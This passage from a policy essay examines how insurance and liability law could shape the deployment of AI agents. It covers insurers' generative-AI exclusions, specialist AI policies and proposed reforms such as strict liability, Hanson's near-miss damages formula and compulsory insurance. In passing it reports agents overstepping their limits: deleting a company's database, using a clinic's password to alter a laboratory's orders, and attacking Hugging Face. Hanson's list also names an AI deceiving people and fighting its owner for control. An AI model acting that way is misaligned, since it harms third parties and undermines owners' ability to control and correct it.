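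*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests tying premiums to safety standards and certification, and compares this to car insurers' discounts for safe driving. An insurer could ask a deployer which systems its agents can reach, what share of actions they take without approval, and whether a separate backup exists. Like Anthropic's research vendor, it could also occasionally plant a dangerous command to see whether the firm's reviewers stop it.

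A ten-person firm's premium may not cover the cost of all this work. Insurers often base business premiums on revenue or payroll, which they can check against a company's accounts, but a premium based on revenue doesn't fall when a company switches on a monitor. Suppose half of an insurer's customers use the monitor and half don't, and the insurer can't tell them apart. It would have to charge each of them $8,400, the average of $2,800 for a firm with the monitor and $14,000 for a firm without it. The firms with the monitor would pay three times what their risk justified, and some would cancel. As they left, the premium would rise towards $14,000.

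Even an insurer willing to inspect its customers would need to know how much each precaution reduces the risk of accidents. To estimate an accident rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, it would need to see about 96 accidents. If 1 in 200 customers had an accident each year, an insurer with 1,000 customers would see five accidents a year, so it would need about 19 years. By then, its estimate would be for models that nobody used any more. Swiss Re could compare Waymo's claims with known mileage and a long history of human driving, but insurers of AI agents have no similar record.

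Insurers could set initial prices by judgement and adjust them as claims arrive, as they do with other new risks. They could also reward precautions whose value doesn't depend on a precise failure rate, such as a payment limit that the bank enforces.

A harder problem is that one fault could cause thousands of claims at once. If 1,000 customers had independent accidents, the insurer would collect $14 million a year and expect to pay out $10 million. It would see more than a dozen accidents in a year only about once in 500 years. But if a faulty update to a popular model caused the same accident at a tenth of its customers, the insurer would owe $200 million, or about 14 years of premiums. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company but worry more about this kind of shared failure, according to AI Central. A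 discount for good monitoring would do little to reduce that risk if all the customers used the same monitor.

### What insurers have excluded

Many businesses may already have some cover for AI without asking for it. Older liability policies often don't mention AI, so they may pay for an accident caused by an agent just as they would for one caused by an employee. Insurers call this silent cover. It does nothing to encourage care, because the premium is the same whether or not the business uses agents.

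Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording to remove cover for harm from generative AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the policy language that most US business insurers use. Its broadest new exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when the harm arises out of generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. A third applies to policies covering products and finished work.

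ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of the third form, defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text or code. A coding agent fits this definition even if all it did was delete a file. The form removes cover even if the business tested its agent or had a person approve every action.

The dental patient would claim for an injury, which a general liability policy is meant to cover. If the firm's policy had the broad exclusion, the insurer could argue that her injury arose out of generative AI, because an agent had deleted the schedule. The exclusion matters less to the laboratory whose orders the agent merged. ISO's standard general liability policy leaves electronic data out of its definition of tangible property, so the laboratory's claim would probably have fallen outside the policy anyway.

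Insurers have prepared to use the exclusions on a large scale. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state-level filing records up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. The number of insurers is much smaller, because an insurer that files the same exclusion in forty states may appear forty times. In data for early 2026, seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the AI exclusion filings, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from the Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents.

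Regulators had rejected fewer than 1% of the filings in that data and approved about 41%. Their objections were often that the wording was too broad or didn't define generative AI properly. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay when a loss is too big for a company's main policy. Insurers therefore seem most worried about the largest accidents, which small companies are least able to pay for themselves.

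Big "I" explains that insurers often get approval for exclusions they may need later, then apply them only to some customers. The insurer AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expects rapid adoption, but thinks some insurers will hold back to avoid losing customers, or will cover AI for a higher premium.

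An insurance exclusion can affect a company's decisions only if the company knows about it. Rosanes notes that large construction companies employ risk managers to follow changes to their policies, while small contractors depend on their broker. A contractor who uses AI for one cost estimate may not realise that he has put cover for a later accident in doubt. In that case he will be no more careful, and if the insurer refuses the claim and he can't pay it himself, the victim will get less.

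A large company that does notice the exclusion has more reason to be careful, because it will pay for any accident itself. It may test its agents more thoroughly or keep them away from dangerous work. It could even become more careful than it would be with full insurance at a flat price, much as pilots took more care once they lost the right to sue. Exclusions are therefore most likely to reduce risky deployment among companies that read their policies and can afford to pay for accidents.

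### What specialist policies cover

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from events such as hacking, has moved in the opposite direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, an opinion piece, reports that leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover some losses involving AI. But a company with $5 million of cyber cover might find that only $500,000 of it applies to AI. For the booking company that lost $2 million when its agent deleted its database, $500,000 would still be far more than the $60,000 it could recover from the developer.

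The booking company might get nothing, though. Cyber policies typically pay when an outsider gets into a system without permission. The agent at PocketOS used a valid token that PocketOS had created, so an insurer could argue that nobody had broken in. Infosecurity Magazine concludes that a policy becomes less likely to pay as a company gives its agents more power to act. This gives companies a reason to limit that power, but only if they understand their policy's wording before an accident.

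Victims of other people's agents may be better insured. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the UK law firm Stewarts, discusses the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access by a person or an AI system, so it may pay a victim's costs of restoring data and some of its lost income. The business that ran the agent can't count on its own cyber policy to pay what it owes the victim. Its professional liability policy may pay instead, but generally only if someone alleges that the business did something wrong.

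The dental laboratory might therefore do better by claiming on its own cyber policy than by suing the firm. The payout would compensate the laboratory without making the firm more careful. The laboratory's insurer could try to recover the money from the firm, but it would face the same rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss.

New policies are designed to fill these gaps. Cowbell, a US insurance company, plans to start selling AI liability cover on 1 January 2027 to small and medium-sized businesses that use agents. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy is meant to cover the business's own losses and other people's claims against it when an AI system exceeds its authority or acts without required approval. It may also cover misdirected payments, injuries and property damage.

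These terms could give a business a reason to set clear limits for its agents, because it is easier to show that an agent exceeded its authority if the business has written that authority down. They might work less well for an engineer who has switched on auto-approval. Her agent didn't skip a required approval, since she no longer required any, and whether it exceeded its authority by using a password she had given it would depend on the wording of the terms.

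Testudo, which sells AI cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, designed its policy for businesses that use other companies' AI systems. The policy covers financial losses that AI errors cause to third parties, as well as injury and property damage. Testudo advertises that it won't require invasive, time-consuming audits, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That makes the policy easier to buy, but an insurer that doesn't look closely at how a business supervises its agents can't charge less for good supervision. At launch, Testudo also refused to cover businesses that customise a model to build their own AI system, which avoids some of the risks that are hardest to judge without an audit.

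Big "I" reports that analysts expect insurers to divide their AI exclusions into two kinds over the next year or so. One would exclude AI completely, and the other would restore cover for AI use that a business disclosed and an insurer could audit. The second kind would give businesses a reason to keep good logs. But the insurer could use those logs to refuse a claim, for example if they showed that an engineer had approved a deletion without reading the prompt.

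## Which changes to liability law are proposed, and what would each do to deployment?

The dental laboratory would probably recover nothing from the software firm today, even if the firm was careless. Most reformers want companies to pay for more of the harm their agents do, but they disagree about whether victims should have to prove carelessness. The rule on proof affects how much testing and monitoring a company pays for and whether it uses the agent at all.

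### Repairing negligence

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence, with some changes, as the main rule for developers, partly because it covers harm from models that nobody has sold. Product liability may not apply when a company hasn't supplied a product to anyone, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

He also thinks stricter rules could stop developers from releasing models that benefit people who never pay for them. Suppose an agent that looks for security holes earns its developer $20 a task, gives strangers $15 worth of added security, and does $25 of harm that no affordable precaution would prevent. The net gain is $10 a task, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $5 and stop. Under negligence, it would owe nothing and continue. It would also continue if the strangers gained nothing,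 even though the harm would then exceed the benefit, unless a court found the release itself careless.

One of the two changes Ramakrishnan proposes to negligence law is a duty to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. In his example, an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and the economic-loss rule may leave the customer without a remedy. The new duty might help the laboratory, because a person who used a clinic's password to alter a stranger's orders could be committing a crime. But the agent mistook the orders for duplicates, and a court would have to decide whether to treat that as an honest mistake.

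His second change would make carelessness easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, a jury could find the developer careless without any other evidence of what it did wrong. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Lawsuits would become cheaper and settlements larger, so developers would have more reason to prevent the worst failures. The change would do less to prevent mistakes that look ordinary, such as a wrong refund.

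Ramakrishnan concedes that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and he doesn't think any change to the liability rules can adequately fix this. His second change might help a little, because a claimant who can win without the developer's test results has less need for them. He concludes that government bodies or independent experts also need the power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

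### Making companies pay without proof of fault

One argument for making developers pay for harm even when they were careful is that some users will always be careless. Most of Anthropic's testers, for example, approved a dangerous command that was right in front of them. Design changes can prevent some of these mistakes. During the Second World War, American bomber pilots kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps, because the two controls were alike and close together. A small rubber wheel on the landing-gear control made the mistake much less likely. AI developers can make similar changes for all their customers at once.

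A developer that had to pay for harm might keep offering its agent and add monitoring. For example, the agent that saves $20 a task does $25 of harm per task when nobody monitors it. A 50-cent AI monitor that stops 89% of the harm would leave $2.75 of harm. The developer could cover both costs by charging $3.25 more per task, and customers would still want the agent.

Making the developer pay for all harm would weaken users' reasons to be careful, though. A user who gives an agent too much access, or deliberately uses it to hurt someone, may be able to prevent the harm more easily than the developer can. The law could let the developer recover money from such users after it has paid the victim, much as British insurers can recover money from others responsible for a self-driving car crash. But if the user can't pay, the developer still bears the loss. Developers could also use their standard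 terms to make all customers, even careful ones, cover the full amount, unless the law prohibited it.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes making manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems. He thinks this makes sense if the companies can prevent the harm most cheaply, consumers are unlikely to respond to the risk themselves, and the remaining accidents are separate enough to insure. He thinks one reason consumers respond weakly is that their health insurers don't charge them more for using risky AI products.

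Logue proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, under which US employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. An agency would award benefits from a fixed schedule, and victims could no longer bring state tort claims for the same harm. The dental patient wouldn't have to show that anyone was careless, though she might still have to show that her infection arose from the use of AI.

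Like other forms of strict liability, the scheme would discourage both overuse and carelessness, and larger benefits would discourage them more. If benefits covered 60% of the harm and every victim claimed, the company in the earlier example would hire good reviewers. If benefits covered 30%, it would run the agent unmonitored.

Logue's condition about separate accidents may not hold for AI agents. He opposes no-fault liability for financial advice partly because a market crash hurts many clients at once. A faulty update to a medical agent could do the same to patients. His scheme wouldn't help the laboratory, because nobody there was physically hurt. For financial AI, he would apply strict liability when a system fails to carry out a task properly. Merging the wrong orders is a similar failure, but the laboratory wasn't using a financial service.

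Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes applying strict liability to all AI because an AI-enabled treadmill, for example, is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. He thinks negligence and product liability are flexible enough to deal with most of the harm, and he would use specific legislation for possible catastrophes. He also argues that no theory of tort law justifies one set of rules for AI and another for everything else. If a careful temp mistakenly merged one laboratory's orders and a careful firm's AI agent did the same to another's, strict liability for AI alone would compensate only the second laboratory. Companies might then keep using people for work that AI agents do more safely.

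That objection is strong against a rule that covers only AI, but weaker against Logue's proposal, which would apply his three conditions to any product or service that causes physical harm.

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, also expect a single rule for all AI to work badly. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on what the AI does and the kind of harm that results. They think courts often won't need to understand a model's internal workings, because a judge can ask whether the company behaved reasonably or whether the design was defective.

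Liability rules that vary by task could be strictest where testing is hardest and mistakes do the most damage. But a general-purpose agent may both answer emails and handle prescriptions, so its developer would struggle to predict which rule would apply, and therefore how much testing was worth paying for. A clinic using the agent would find this easier because it chooses the agent's tasks, which makes varied rules more practical for deployers than for developers.

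### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for advanced AI and punitive damages for accidents that nearly became catastrophes. He wants developers to pay in advance for disasters too large for any company to pay for afterwards.

Suppose a flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 million accident and a 1 in a million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster adds $1 million of expected harm, but a developer that couldn't pay damages on that scale would ignore most of it. If a court added $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected liability would rise by the same $1 million (0.001 × $1 billion), which would give it a reason to test for the flaw or delay the release.

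The addition is hard to set because nobody knows the chance of disaster. If the chance were 1 in 10 million instead, the right addition would be $100 million. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, though it lets courts consider the harm that might have happened. A billion-dollar award for a $1 million accident would be far above that ratio.

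Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* would replace some of this guesswork with a formula. For certain harms involving AI, he would apply strict liability and set damages at D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed extra amount and F a multiplier above 1, both of which lawmakers would choose. N is how many of the following eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
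- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it intentionally deceived people
- its owner was negligent in monitoring it
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property that didn't belong to its owner

Suppose M is $1 million, H is $10 million and F is 2. A general-purpose agent whose owner monitored it negligently could meet three of the conditions, so the owner would owe ($1 million + $10 million) × 2³ = $88 million. Proper monitoring would remove one condition and halve the damages to $44 million. If all eight conditions applied, the owner would owe about $2.8 billion.

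The same numbers would be far too high for ordinary office agents. A well-monitored general-purpose agent that did $50,000 of damage would still cost its owner $4.2 million, because it would meet two conditions. No company would use the agent in the earlier example on those terms. If M were close to zero and F were 1.2, the owner would pay about 1.4 times the harm with good monitoring and 1.7 times without it. The company would gain $4.80 a task with good reviewers and lose about $23 a task without them, so it would keep the agent and pay for the reviewers.

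Hanson doesn't set values for M and F, and thinks people who disagree about the risk of disaster could still agree on the formula. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in the disaster scenario, as saying the rule might help if governments enforced it worldwide. Hanson also wants some of the money to go to a much wider group than the victims.

Large penalties for near misses would give owners a strong reason to hide them. If an agent tried to deceive its owner and failed, the owner might be the only one who knew. Counting negligent monitoring against owners encourages them to monitor, but it doesn't make them report what they find. The formula would work better if incident reports were compulsory and whistleblowers were protected.

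### Compulsory insurance

A company with $1 million cannot pay an $88 million award. Hanson would therefore require anyone at substantial risk of liability to show that they could pay, usually by buying insurance.

For a small deployer, an ordinary policy might be enough. The dental firm had little reason to insure voluntarily. If the law required cover, the firm would save money by spending $5,000 on a monitor that cut the premium from $14,000 to $2,800. If the agent saved the firm less than the $7,800 a year that the monitor and premium cost together, the firm would stop using it.

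This assumes that an insurer offers cover and can check whether the monitor is on. If insurers refuse to cover AI agents, compulsory insurance becomes a ban on them. Lawmakers could set a low minimum for cover or provide public cover where no insurer will, but too low a minimum would leave most of the damage from a large accident uncompensated.

The Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, shows how an industry can share the cost of larger accidents. A large nuclear plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, operators across the country contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which makes roughly $16 billion available. After the most serious accidents, operators also can't avoid liability by arguing that they weren't careless.

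Suppose ten AI developers joined a similar pool and one of them caused a $10.5 billion accident. If that developer's insurance paid the first $500 million and the ten split the rest equally, each would pay $1 billion. The developer that caused the accident would pay no more into the pool than the others, which weakens its reason to be careful, but the other nine would have a strong reason to inspect its work. Nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants after Three Mile Island, although they were also under heavy public and regulatory pressure.

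The Price-Anderson cap also limits the incentive to prevent accidents, because an operator owes no more for a $1 trillion accident than for a $16 billion one. Congress set the cap partly to get companies to build nuclear plants at all. A similar cap for AI could encourage developers to take risks they would avoid if they had to pay for all the damage.

### Safe harbours for audited developers

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it has met a stated standard. The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed a strong one, with civil immunity for harm from AI models that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill offered only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove, according to the California Senate Appropriations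 Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is weaker still. Under its final terms, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Late amendments made clear that audits are voluntary, which the software trade group BSA welcomed. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state has until 1 May to publish its criteria for approving auditors.

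SB 813 may therefore change little in court, since a careful company could probably have used a good audit in its defence anyway. Its main effect may be to create auditors whose findings judges and insurers trust. A companion law, AB 1405, will require auditors to register from 2029 and bar them from evaluating their own earlier work. However, the audits will examine controls a company needs to comply with state law, and may not measure how often its agent fails at a particular customer's job.

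The best argument for a stronger safe harbour is that it would reward companies for letting someone check their systems, whereas under ordinary liability the evidence from a check can be used against them. The danger is that a company stops being careful once it has the certificate. Suppose an audit cuts the liability share of the company in the earlier example from 0.6 to 0.3. Before the audit, the company gains $9 a task by using good reviewers. Afterwards, it gains $12.50 a task by running the agent unmonitored. It would willingly pay for the audit, and its agent would do five times as much harm.

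If the audit required good reviewers and checked that they caught planted errors, the company would gain $10.50 a task. That is still $1.50 more than without the audit, so over 10,000 tasks the company would pay up to $15,000 for the audit. A safe harbour can therefore reward monitoring, but only if the standard is demanding and the auditor checks that the company keeps meeting it.

### The bills in Congress

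Congress hasn't passed a law on liability for AI agents. Any bill it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Dickinson Wright says the bill aims to close the gap left by hacking laws that require intent. MeriTalk reports that it sets separate tests for the companies that run agents (operators) and those that build them (developers). Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards.

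The legal test for developers gives them a stronger reason to investigate than the recklessness test gives operators. A developer couldn't safely avoid testing, because a court might find that it had reason to know what testing would have shown. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so an operator that never checked what its agent could reach might escape liability.

It is also unclear how a court would decide that software had been reckless. Hawley said in an op-ed before the announcement that he would make users liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. On that reading, the dental firm probably wouldn't be liable for its first accident, but it might be liable for a second if it changed nothing.

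Murphy says the bill would threaten the heads of big AI companies with prison. That could deter executives whose companies couldn't pay for a disaster, because neither bankruptcy nor insurance would protect them from prison.

The bill might not lead to more human monitoring. Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, told a Senate hearing that agents often act too quickly and too often for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Companies instead use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If courts accept this practice, "reasonable safeguards" will probably mean AI monitors and restricted access.

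The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, covers more kinds of harm. It would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims over them, according to Hawley's office. That would settle whether AI systems count as products, which courts are still deciding, and give developers more reason to adopt safer designs that competitors already use. The bill also contains a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which might restrict contract terms like those that left the booking company with most of its loss.

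Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", according to a law-firm summary that Ramakrishnan quotes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, would write and enforce the detailed rules. The agency could act before an accident and wouldn't need a victim who can afford to sue. But the duty, as quoted, covers harm to users, and the laboratory wasn't a user.

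### Would federal law replace state law?

Most US tort law is state law, so a broad federal override (pre-emption) could matter more than any of these bills. If Congress barred state claims against developers and put nothing in their place, developers' share of liability for harm to strangers could fall close to zero. Deployers would still be liable, but a ten-person firm can't pay large damages or change how the model works.

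The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without a new statute. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

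The leading bill in Congress now restricts state law less than an earlier draft did. The June 2026 draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI and required the biggest developers to hire independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Act would preserve generally applicable law and state rules for deployers and users.

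Ordinary negligence claims would therefore probably survive. On 19 November, Trahan proposed going further by letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes a complete override less likely, although the final wording could still change.

### Slower deployment and foreign rivals

Supporters of pre-emption worry that different rules in each state will slow innovation and make US companies less competitive. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this argument in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). The argument supports a single national rule more clearly than it supports a lenient one.

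Stricter liability would slow some deployment, and sometimes it should, as with the unmonitored $20 agent. But it can also stop useful work, as it seems to have done when suppliers stopped supplying careful implant makers along with careless ones. That risk is greatest if damages far exceed the harm or if much of an agent's benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

Foreign developers wouldn't automatically gain an advantage in the US, because a Chinese company whose agent injured an American patient could face the same claim as a US company. But the patient might find it much harder to collect. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign providers to register, which might make them easier to sue. Without an effective rule like this, a US hospital that used a foreign agent could have to pay the developer's share of the damages as well as its own. A hospital that understood this would have a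 reason to choose a developer it could sue, while a start-up with no assets might choose the cheapest agent.
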